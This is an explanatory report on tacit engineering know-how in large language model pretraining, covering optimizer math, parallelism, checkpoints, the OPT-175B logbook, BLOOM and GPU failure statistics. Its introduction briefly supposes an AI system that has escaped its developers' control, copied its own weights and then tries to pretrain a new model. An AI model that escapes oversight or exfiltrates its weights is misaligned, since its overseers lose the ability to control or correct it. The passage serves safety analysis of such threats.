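# Tacit engineering knowledge and failure modes in large-scale pretraining

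## What is a large pretraining run, and what does tacit knowledge mean here?

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of making a large language model. The model starts as a network of random numbers, called parameters or weights, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The basic procedure is public, and a student can run a toy version on one machine in an afternoon. A large run applies the same procedure on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do nearly all the arithmetic, and keeps them synchronized for weeks or months. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, lists about 16,000 GPUs for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

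Runs of this size break down often, and the engineers who complete them draw on experience that few of them have published. How much of that experience a newcomer would need matters to a start-up or government that wants its own model, and it also matters for AI safety. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control could copy its own weights with an ordinary file transfer, but to make a new model from scratch it would have to complete a pretraining run. It would then face much the same problem as a group of people with money and chips but nobody from a leading laboratory. A lack of know-how might hold up either of them for a long time if that know-how exists only in the memories and habits of a small number of people, but not if it is in public papers and code. Most of the evidence comes from human teams, so conclusions about AI systems rest partly on analogy.

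### One training step

A pretraining run repeats one short loop. In Foreman's main example, a small model with 2 billion parameters, the loop ran for 154,391 steps and covered 7.77 trillion tokens, or about 50 million per step.

Each step starts with a batch of text. For every position in the batch, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text. It is the average, over the $N$ tokens of the batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

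$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $x_{<i}$ for the text before token $x_i$. A model that gave every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4. Foreman's small model finished with a loss of 2.03, the same as a model that always gives the right token a probability of 13%.

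The computer then works backwards through the network to find the gradient $g_t$, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The gradient norm is the overall size of this list of numbers. Engineers watch it because it can give early warning of trouble. In Foreman's trials of an 80-billion-parameter model, the gradient norm went to infinity one step before anything unusual appeared in the loss.

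Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The usual choice is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For each parameter it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

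Both averages start at zero and so come out too small at first. AdamW corrects for this with $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and then changes the weights. In the form that most software uses, the update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size and follows a schedule, typically rising during a warm-up period and then declining over a long period. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The term with $\lambda$ is weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

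The division cancels the scale of the gradient, so a parameter whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves by roughly $\eta_t$ per step, whether those gradients are large or small. With Loshchilov and Hutter's defaults, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the numerator averages over about the last ten steps and the denominator over about the last thousand. If gradients suddenly grow, the numerator catches up long before the denominator, and the steps are too large for a while.

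Although this formula is well known, someone who took it from one document and the decay coefficient $\lambda$ from another could ruin a run even if both documents were correct. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm, the base learning rate does not multiply the decay term. In PyTorch, the most common software library for this work, it does, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for language models. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0003, PyTorch would shrink each weight by 0.003% per step. The original algorithm would shrink it by up to 10% per step, and the model would learn almost nothing.

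### Many GPUs, one step

Training needs far more memory than the finished model does. Foreman counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy and AdamW's two averages. For 405 billion parameters, that is about 6.5 terabytes, and the GPUs Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each. So engineers have to divide the model, as well as the work, among GPUs.

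- Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The groups combine their gradients before anyone updates the weights. Common variants save memory by spreading the weights, gradients and optimizer averages over the groups.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the weight matrices inside each layer. The GPUs must then exchange partial results at every layer, and because of this traffic, according to *WLB-LLM* (2025), engineers typically keep tensor parallelism inside one node, a single server that usually holds eight GPUs.
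- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a consecutive block of layers and passes small portions of the batch from block to block, as on an assembly line. A block with nothing to work on yet sits idle.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Different GPUs hold different sub-networks.

Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run that used data, tensor, pipeline and context parallelism, the last of which divides long passages of text among GPUs.

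Nearly all such training is synchronous, meaning no GPU begins the next step until every gradient has arrived. Each step therefore takes as long as its slowest participant. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces how the delay spreads. One slow GPU holds up the others that share its layers, so their block of the pipeline runs late. This delays the gradient from that copy of the model, and every other copy waits. Teams mostly avoid asynchronous schemes, in which fast workers run ahead or slow workers' updates are dropped, because they fear a less accurate model.

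In the same study, Lin and colleagues measured the effect of this waiting on 3,079 pretraining jobs, each on at least 128 GPUs, that ran at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, between January and May 2024. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst cases wasted 45% of the resources they held. The slowdown was not worst in the biggest jobs. More often than faulty machines, the causes were an uneven division of layers between pipeline blocks, batches in which some GPUs drew longer texts than others, and pauses while the software cleared unused memory. These problems come from how the work is arranged, and engineers have to know to look for them.

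A GPU that fails, rather than just running slowly, stops the whole job. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) shows that a single failure takes out more capacity when more GPUs share each layer.

### What a checkpoint must contain

When a job stops, everything in the machines' memory is lost, so every large run regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume from a given step. Foreman's list of what a checkpoint contains closely matches the one in *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's system for saving and loading checkpoints.

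| Saved item | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, in high precision | There is nothing to resume |
| AdamW's averages $m$ and $v$ | The optimizer starts again from a handful of gradients |
| Step number and learning-rate schedule | The learning rate and the corrections to $m$ and $v$ take the wrong values |
| Position in the data, with any half-assembled batch | The model repeats some text or misses some |
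| State of the random-number generators | Nobody can replay the run exactly, which makes faults harder to trace |

Foreman measured a 232-gigabyte checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model and found that each plain save stopped training for about 24 seconds. The files must also load onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that wrote them, because a run often resumes with fewer machines or with the model divided differently. Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 times over six months when a checkpoint was converted to a new arrangement to resume pretraining at ByteDance.

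They also warn that bad designs for saving are hard to notice at small scale and can crash a large job. In a case Foreman reports, the Argonne software saved in the background while training continued, to avoid the 24-second stop. On 512 nodes, the background writes competed with the gradient traffic for the same network and crashed the job. The simple remedy, learned only after the job failed, was to limit how many processes write at once.

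### Kinds of tacit knowledge

That line was tacit knowledge, at least in a loose sense, until somebody wrote it down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is that swimmers stay afloat by never quite emptying their lungs, and generally don't know they do this.

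The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratory science. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) studies a Russian measurement that Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat. It defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The words "or have not" make the term much broader, so that it includes trade secrets and details for which a journal had no space. They also bring in what Collins calls mismatched salience, in which the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling and the newcomer does not know what to ask.

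In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as in riding a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, as in the proper use of a language, and Collins sees no way at present to make it explicit. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", and the people who have it could make it explicit, at least a piece at a time. Collins adds that all three look the same to a person who lacks them. This complicates the study of pretraining, because a team whose run fails cannot tell from the failure whether it lacked a skill or information that others had kept secret.

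Balance and touch hardly matter in pretraining, so a slightly different way of dividing tacit knowledge is more useful here. Some know-how is unwritten by choice. A company keeps a recipe from its rivals, or an engineer fixes a problem and never writes it up. Such know-how could be published at any time, or leave with an employee, but it is easy to mistake for a deeper kind of tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013) notes in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that Collins considers secrets tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. Lynch himself argues that such cases show the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is blurred, and that people can exploit this strategically. For example, a laboratory that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons may well prefer to describe them as an art.

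Other know-how is hard to put into words even for someone willing to try. The economists Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, give three reasons: the performance may be too fast to describe, the performer may not know why it works, and a list of details loses the pattern that joins them. In their account, a manual works best when the work is slow, the setting is standard and the parts interact simply. Pretraining is slow enough that an engineer can often stop and think for an hour, but its setting is not standard and its parts interact in complicated ways. Foreman's list of what to retune for each machine, model configuration and software version includes compiler settings, communication software settings, and the stability of the optimizer in BF16, the low-precision number format standard in training. Short tests are also unreliable. In the 80-billion-parameter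 trials, the optimizer with the safest-looking range of learning rates failed first.

The boundary between these two sorts of know-how depends on how much effort people put in. Nelson and Winter quote psychologists who doubted that anyone could land an aeroplane after memorising a paragraph on how to do it, but point out that in emergencies people on the ground have talked untrained passengers down by radio. They argue that what matters in practice is whether putting the knowledge into words takes so much effort that nobody does it.

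Finally, much know-how is held in an organisation's tools and routines rather than by any one person. Nelson and Winter write that "organizations remember by doing": each member knows which signal calls for which response, and a firm that acquired all the ingredients and the recipe would still lack this coordination. Tools can take over some of it. A hung training job is hard to spot because its processes still appear to be running. Argonne's engineers learned to rely on one sign, that the job has stopped writing to its log, and built that rule into their launch software. On a Friday evening in May 2026, a job stopped logging after step 37 with no error message. Half an hour later the software killed it, replaced one machine as a guess at the cause, and restarted the job without human intervention. Collins describes a similar change in physics, where a packaged "turnkey" method removes the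 need for the skill. Argonne's software is public, so newcomers can use its rule without having to discover it themselves. The habits of the people who decide what to do when the software has no rule are much harder to copy, and companies seldom publish the working notes that would show them. Meta did so in 2022, with the logbook for its OPT-175B model.

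## What did the OPT-175B logbook record?

OPT-175B is a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained in late 2021 to match GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. When Meta released the model in May 2022, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that Meta would also release all its development notes, including the full logbook. The engineers on duty wrote the 114-page logbook during the run, adding each new entry at the top of a shared document. A Hacker News reader called nharada described it as "the true secret sauce" because so few people publish the tricks that get such models to train properly. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a later family of models, cites the logbook as a rare example of its kind.

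### A month of false starts

Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), a set of unofficial notes on a workshop. One of the engineers, Susan Zhang, described the run there. The team planned to train on 300 billion tokens, which they calculated would take about 33 days without interruption. That left roughly two months to design the model and choose its settings.

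The team rented Nvidia A100 GPUs from a cloud provider. The names of its software tools suggest that the provider was Microsoft Azure. The team was allotted 1,024 GPUs, but *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports training on 992, or 124 nodes of eight. The other four nodes were presumably spares.

The team first tested many details of the code and data at once on a smaller model, in what it called "kitchen-sink" runs. These runs exposed serious problems with the dataset while they were still easy to fix, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. Zhang and colleagues dropped several parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because they tended to make the gradient norm spike in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

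Small trials helped less at larger scale. The team spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings that had worked for another project in their laboratory, then reduced the weight decay, moved towards the published GPT-3 settings and adjusted the limit on gradient size. They reversed many of these changes. Eventually they found a bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among GPUs. Some of the earlier trials had therefore been wasted, because the team had been comparing settings with code that did not compute what they thought it did.

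Run 11 was the first attempt at the full model, using the team's best guesses. The engineers then tightened the gradient limit again, tried a published equation meant to improve stability, replaced one standard activation function (GeLU) with a simpler one (ReLU), and changed how the model represents word order. They also realised they had to keep some GPUs spare to replace ones that failed. The loss curves and other live measurements still showed major problems, so they ended run 11 and started a new series of runs, numbered 12, that followed other teams' published settings as closely as they could.

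Little of this was systematic. In an abstract circulated by Fu (2023) in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Zhang says such experimentation looks "rather haphazard", because no team has enough computing time to test every choice separately. According to Teague's notes, the OPT engineers settled most decisions by debate among themselves. Money was part of the reason. In the logbook, the team put the cost of idle nodes at $2,500 an hour, so stopping for a day to think would cost $60,000. The hourly figure comes to about $2.44 per GPU if it covers all 1,024.

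### Two months of restarts

Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures and more than 100 machines removed from the job. They estimated at least 70 automatic restarts from the difference between the number of machines removed and the number of manual restarts, which assumes about one bad machine per restart. The true number is lower if a single round of tests sometimes found several bad machines, and higher if the job sometimes crashed and restarted on the same machines.

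Taken at face value, 105 restarts in 63 days average about one every 14 hours, but they were not evenly spaced. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions from hardware, infrastructure and external causes in one two-week stretch of Meta's records.

The typical incident was a failed node, which could be harder to find than to replace. When the whole job stops, the error messages tend to come from the communication software on machines that are only waiting. The same survey cites engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who found that about 82.5% of errors came from particular nodes or devices, although users mostly saw a general communication error. In a manual restart, the OPT team paused the run, ran diagnostic tests on the nodes, cordoned off any that failed, and resumed from the last checkpoint.

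*Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes the entry "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", whose label suggests that run 12 had already been relaunched dozens of times. Another entry reads "We need to swap out 68", and a third records that somebody had replaced nodes 1 and 39 in the cloud provider's web interface. The scheduling program listed each node as working, idle or withdrawn as suspect, and the engineers edited these lists by hand while the job was waiting. They also spent large parts of the day watching the loss curves.

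Spare machines shortened these stops but led to an accident that the team's skill with neural networks would not have prevented. While refilling the pool of spares, the cloud provider's staff "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster", according to a logbook entry that another reader quoted in the same Hacker News discussion.

How much of the two months went into training that counted? Meta's closing note on the run puts the total work at $4.30\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and Zhang and colleagues report a speed of up to $147\times10^{12}$ operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, 1,024 GPUs would have needed

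$$\frac{4.30\times10^{23}}{1{,}024\times147\times10^{12}}\approx 2.86\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 33\ \text{days.}$$

That is 52% of the 63 days between the first and last dates. Zhang has elsewhere given the length of the run as 56 days, which raises the share to 59%. The seven-day difference may be the time spent on run 11. Using 992 GPUs in the formula instead of 1,024 adds about two percentage points to each figure.

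This figure is closer to effective training time than to uptime, as people often call it, because it also excludes steps that the GPUs completed but the team later discarded. It is probably low, since the GPUs would have spent more than 33 days on useful work if their average speed was below the reported 147 trillion operations per second.

The survey's estimate of the waste is higher, at 56% of the actual 57 days, because it assumes an ideal run would have taken 25. The difference seems to come from the operation count. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives $3.15\times10^{23}$ in total, which would take almost exactly 25 days on 992 GPUs. Meta's total works out at about eight per parameter per token, probably because its software saved memory by computing part of each step twice. The higher count is the better basis because it also fits the 33 days that the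 team planned for. Depending on the count, between two fifths and three fifths of the 57 days produced nothing that ended up in the model.

### FP16 and the loss scale

Hardware failures delayed training, but the team knew how to handle them. Divergences were harder to deal with. Many of them showed up in the loss scale, a number the team used because it stored the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range.

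The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, and the smallest above zero is about $6\times10^{-8}$. Many gradients in a large model are smaller than that. The computer rounds them to zero, and the weights they belong to stop learning. The usual cure is to multiply the loss by a large number $S$ before computing the gradients. Since the gradient of a multiple is the same multiple of the gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta\,(S\cdot L) = S\cdot\nabla_\theta L,$$

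every gradient grows by the same factor, and the program divides by $S$ again, in a more precise format, before it updates the weights. With $S = 65{,}536$, a gradient of $10^{-8}$ becomes about 0.00066, which FP16 can store easily.

If $S$ is too large, the biggest gradients overflow and become infinite. Dynamic loss scaling, which the OPT team used, therefore adjusts $S$ during training. In a typical version, the program checks each step for infinite values. If it finds any, it skips the update and halves $S$. After a long enough stretch without an overflow, it doubles $S$. When adding up gradients from $N$ GPUs, the team also divided by $\sqrt{N}$ twice instead of by $N$ once, so that the intermediate numbers were less likely to become too big or too small.

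An occasional skipped step does no harm. But if the gradients keep growing, $S$ keeps halving, and 16 halvings take it from 65,536 to 1. Below 1, the program is shrinking the gradients because they would overflow FP16 even unscaled. As $S$ approaches zero, nearly all the small gradients round to zero, and the model effectively stops learning.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that three things tended to happen together: the loss diverged, the loss scale crashed to zero, and the overall size of the final layer's activations (its outputs) spiked. They do not say which caused which, but the engineers used the pattern to decide how far back to go. When the loss diverged, they looked for an earlier checkpoint at which the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. They resumed from there with a lower learning rate, and the job recovered.

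This know-how turned out to be easy to write down. It fits in two sentences, and anyone training in FP16 could have used it the day after publication. The two sentences don't specify how much to lower the learning rate or for how long. The engineers decided that case by case, and their published learning-rate curve shows what they chose but not how they would have chosen in a different run.

Training in BF16, another 16-bit number format, would have avoided the loss scale. BF16 covers a range up to about $3\times10^{38}$, so models trained in it generally need no loss scaling, though its precision is eight times coarser than FP16's. The A100 supports it. According to Teague, not using it was an oversight, and somebody in the audience remarked that FP16's instability was already known. The missing knowledge was neither secret nor hard to put into words, but five capable engineers at a leading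 company had not picked it up, or had not seen that it mattered for them.

### What the team changed in mid-run

The original plan was to raise the learning rate to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it gradually to a tenth of that. That peak looks high for the model's size. From the smallest OPT model to the second largest, the peak rate falls or stays level as the models grow, reaching 0.00008 for the 66-billion-parameter model, but it rises again for OPT-175B. The high rate alone may not explain OPT-175B's instability, because according to Teague's notes the 66-billion-parameter model was even more unstable, despite its lower rate and smaller size.

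The second main adjustment was to gradient clipping, which limits the size of any single correction. If the gradient norm $\lVert g\rVert$ exceeds a threshold $c$, the program shrinks the whole gradient to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

The team lowered the gradient clipping threshold $c$ from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training. A tighter threshold matters when only some steps exceed it, because an unusual batch of text then counts for less in AdamW's running averages, relative to the ordinary batches around it. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would change very little, because AdamW divides out the overall scale.

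Other changes were closer to experiments on the live model.

| Change | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, from an earlier checkpoint | The job recovered and continued | Used repeatedly |
| Clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.3 | Training became more stable early on | Kept for part of the run |
| Plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | Progress stalled quickly | Dropped |
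| Loss scale reset by hand | Some divergences recovered, others did not | Occasional remedy |
| Newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training software | Activations grew less and training sped up | Kept |

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, without AdamW's division by recent gradient size. The gain from the Megatron update is harder to explain, since a software update is not supposed to change the mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report that it helped but don't explain why. The team also had no access to parts of the hardware and software, according to Teague, and settings that suited one generation of Nvidia chips did not suit the next.

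The team had only one model and one set of machines, so it could not test these remedies against a control. It could only compare the curve before and after each change, and a run that recovered might have recovered anyway. This is weak evidence for any particular remedy but better evidence that trial and error can be enough. Although nobody could repeat the run exactly, it produced a model that roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard language tasks and did worse on three, when neither model was given worked examples.

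### BLOOM, a few months later

BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained a model of nearly the same size, BLOOM, in the spring of 2022 and kept its own public chronicles. *BLOOM* (2024) credits hundreds of researchers with the model as a whole, but *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, an account by Hugging Face, the AI company that helped to organise the project, credits a small group of dedicated people with making the training possible. It says that the "hidden knowledge" of how to train such models gets hardly any attention.

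The BigScience engineers practiced before training BLOOM. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, includes their chronicle of experiments with a 108-billion-parameter model in 2021 and a separate "prequel" covering the preparations for BLOOM itself. They also had more time than the OPT team. The final run used 384 A100s on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and lasted from 11 March to 5 July. Hugging Face's *bloom 1b1*, a description of a smaller BLOOM model, lists another 32 GPUs in reserve from the start, a precaution the OPT team adopted only during run 11.

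BLOOM's training run lost one or two GPUs a week, according to the survey. OPT-175B had nearly twelve hardware restarts a week on about two and a half times as many GPUs, so its rate per GPU was roughly two to five times as high. The two teams counted slightly different things, but the gap is too wide for cluster size alone to explain. The condition of the rented machines probably explains much of the difference.

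BLOOM also used a different number format, BF16. GENCI, the agency that provides France's national supercomputers, reports a sustained speed of 156 trillion operations per second per GPU, half the A100's peak in that format. At that speed, and with OPT's operation count per parameter and token, training BLOOM on 350 billion tokens would take about 97 days of computing, or 84% of the 116-day run. This estimate is rough and assumes that the two teams measured speed in the same way, but it suggests that a model of this size could be trained in 2022 without losing as much time as Meta's run did.

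### Which of these problems remain?

Engineers no longer have to restart failed jobs by hand. Monitoring programs collect regular signals from every machine and treat a machine that stops sending them as failed. Software that records the latest exchanges between GPUs helps to show where a stalled job got stuck. Some systems now keep recent checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring machines, which makes it practical to save much more often. Foreman teaches automatic restarts in an introductory course.

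Later reports show the results. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese models, gives an average of four days between hardware failures, weekly uptime consistently above 99%, and a longest uninterrupted session of twelve days. Meta has also improved a great deal. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports effective training time of 95% to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU computation fell from the leading cause of interruptions there to the fourth after engineers worked through specific kinds of failure and began aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips.

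These tools help only the teams that set them up. The Salamandra models were trained on a supercomputer that had not yet entered regular service, and somebody had to submit a new job by hand after every error. The team notes in its report that the cluster's standard scheduler can queue the next job in advance. *LLM360 K2* (2025), about an open model with 65 billion parameters, describes a routine similar to that of the OPT engineers, with a hardware problem almost every week, four spare nodes beside the sixty in use, and a relaunch from the latest checkpoint after each failure.

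BF16 has removed the collapsing loss scale, which Meta's engineers used to decide where to restart, but training can still be unstable. Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on its TPU chips, which compute in BF16, and Teague still records periodic spikes in PaLM's loss. The engineers got past them by restarting from before each spike and skipping a few batches of text.

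## How often does hardware fail, and how does a run recover?

Most interruptions to a large run happen because a chip, cable or program fails, not because of a problem with the loss. The job stops, and someone has to restart it. The best-known public count of these interruptions covers 54 days of pretraining for Llama 3 405B, which Meta ran on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

### The Llama 3 count

The job stopped 466 times in those 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta planned 47 of these stops for work such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unexpected.

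| Cause | Count | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Other GPU problems, including silent data corruption | 48 | 11.5% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

The last column divides each count by 419 because one of the paper's percentages is wrong. The paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. Its text also gives 58.7% for all GPU problems, which is the sum of the printed percentages, but the counts give 268 out of 419, or 64%. Later papers have repeated the 58.7%, including *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's other headline figure, 78% for confirmed or suspected hardware problems, does match the counts if one leaves out network faults and includes unexplained timeouts.

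Despite 466 stops in 54 days, Meta reports more than 90% effective training time, compared with between 40% and 60% for OPT-175B. Its engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the other stops. The lost time averages under 17 minutes per stop, even if the stops caused all of it.

### From one GPU to 100,000

Dividing 54 days by the 419 unplanned stops gives a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 3.1 hours. Other papers often quote a shorter interval. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) gives 2.78 hours and attributes it to hardware alone, but that figure counts all 466 stops, including the ones Meta planned.

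A job on $N$ GPUs stops when any one of them fails. If they fail independently and at the same steady rate, the rates add up, and the job's MTTF is that of a single GPU divided by $N$:

$$\text{MTTF}(N) = \frac{H}{N}, \qquad H \approx 3.093\ \text{h}\times 16{,}384 \approx 50{,}700\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

At this rate, a single GPU would fail about once in almost six years. A server with eight GPUs would fail about once in nine months, so somebody who has only worked on one machine may never have seen a failure. A job on 2,048 GPUs would fail about once a day, and a job on 100,000 about every half hour.

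Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked this rule against 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, which together had about 24,000 A100 GPUs and ran 4 million jobs. They report that the rule held well for jobs using from 32 to about 4,000 GPUs. On RSC-1, the larger cluster, they counted 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days (a node-day is one server running for one day). From this rate they project an MTTF of 1.8 hours for a job with 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for one with 131,072.

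The most quoted figure from Kokolis and colleagues is a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 7.9 hours at 1,024 GPUs, but a rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days implies about 29 hours for a job of that size. One 1,024-GPU job crashed and was requeued 35 times, which may have lowered the average, although Kokolis and colleagues don't make that connection. Scaling up from 7.9 hours would predict a failure every 30 minutes for a job the size of Llama 3's, about six times as often as that job failed.

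The best and worst of the other records differ by a factor of five when converted to the same unit. The figures for Meta's later run come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, and those for BLOOM come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*. The last row comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which studies a cluster of 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs.

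| Run or cluster | GPUs in the job | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion parameters | 9,600 | 14 hours | 134,000 |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,500 |
| Meta, RSC-2 | over 128 | varies with size | 82,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 32,000 to 65,000 |
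| Meta, RSC-1 | over 128 | varies with size | 29,500 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 |

Part of the spread comes from what each team counts. Lablup counts every abnormal end to a training session, including some that operators caused. The ByteDance row leaves out 20 restarts for code changes. Better monitoring also raises the count. When Meta added a health check for a fault it had not checked for before, the measured failure rate tended to go up, even though the machines had not gotten worse.

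The true failure rate also varies over time. On RSC-1 it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a single year. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, failed file system connections became prominent in spring 2024, and a few nodes with bad network links raised the rate that summer. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier workloads wore out RSC-1's GPUs, which technicians replaced about three times as often as those in RSC-2.

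Some machines in a cluster fail more often than others. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 "lemon" nodes, less than 2% of either cluster, that repeatedly caused jobs to fail without triggering the usual health checks. Once engineers could find and remove them, the failure rate for jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. New clusters may have more lemon nodes, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* gives this as one reason for its team's interruptions. Evidence conflicts on whether newer chips are more reliable. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure for the H100 twice as long as the A100's, while *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s, perhaps because H100s have more memory.

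A failure rate measured on one cluster is a poor guide to another. Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or about 30,000 GPU-hours per failure. The rate they measured on their own 32,000-GPU job would imply a failure about every 50 minutes at that scale. The causes of failure also change. On that job, faults in high-bandwidth memory had become the leading cause, at 23% of interruptions. Faults in devices on the server's internal PCIe connections had risen from a negligible share to 18%, partly because of a firmware bug in the solid-state drives.

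### From fault to restart

ByteRobust, the system that Wan and colleagues describe, handles failures on ByteDance's training clusters. In three months it identified 38,236 explicit failures, which leave an error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as a hung job, which leave no clear trace. (The rows of the paper's table add up to slightly more, 39,687 and 6,096.) About one failure in seven was implicit, and these take the longest to resolve. The totals cover 778,135 jobs of all sizes, so they don't show how often a single large run fails.

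Recovery starts with detecting the fault. ByteRobust detects an explicit failure in about a minute, but when a job hangs, the communication software may take 30 or 60 minutes to time out. ByteRobust therefore checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network parts every 30, and it flags a possible hang if no data has crossed the network for ten minutes. Meta's research clusters run health checks on every node every five minutes. False alarms would stop healthy jobs, so engineers tuned the checks to fail during fewer than 1% of the jobs that finish successfully.

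Finding the faulty machine is harder because all the machines waiting for it look just as stuck. Meta wrote a tool that reads every GPU's record of its recent exchanges with the others. When a job hangs, the tool finds the exchange that is holding up all the others, then identifies the GPUs that never joined it or joined but made no progress. Engineers tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the right server in 97.8% of them and included it on a short list in the rest.

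ByteDance's ByteRobust often removes a whole group of machines before anyone knows exactly which ones are faulty. It compares which line of code each process has reached. Most healthy machines will be waiting at the same line, so it treats the rest as suspect and removes the whole group they belong to. In one example with 16 machines, 12 had reached the same point, while the four that formed one pipeline had stopped elsewhere. ByteRobust removed all four and restarted the job. On a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines to get rid of one or two bad ones, which is a small loss when more than a thousand others are standing idle. In another case, it removed six machines from a job that had hung during an evaluation. Engineers then stress-tested the six for several days before finding that two had defective cores.

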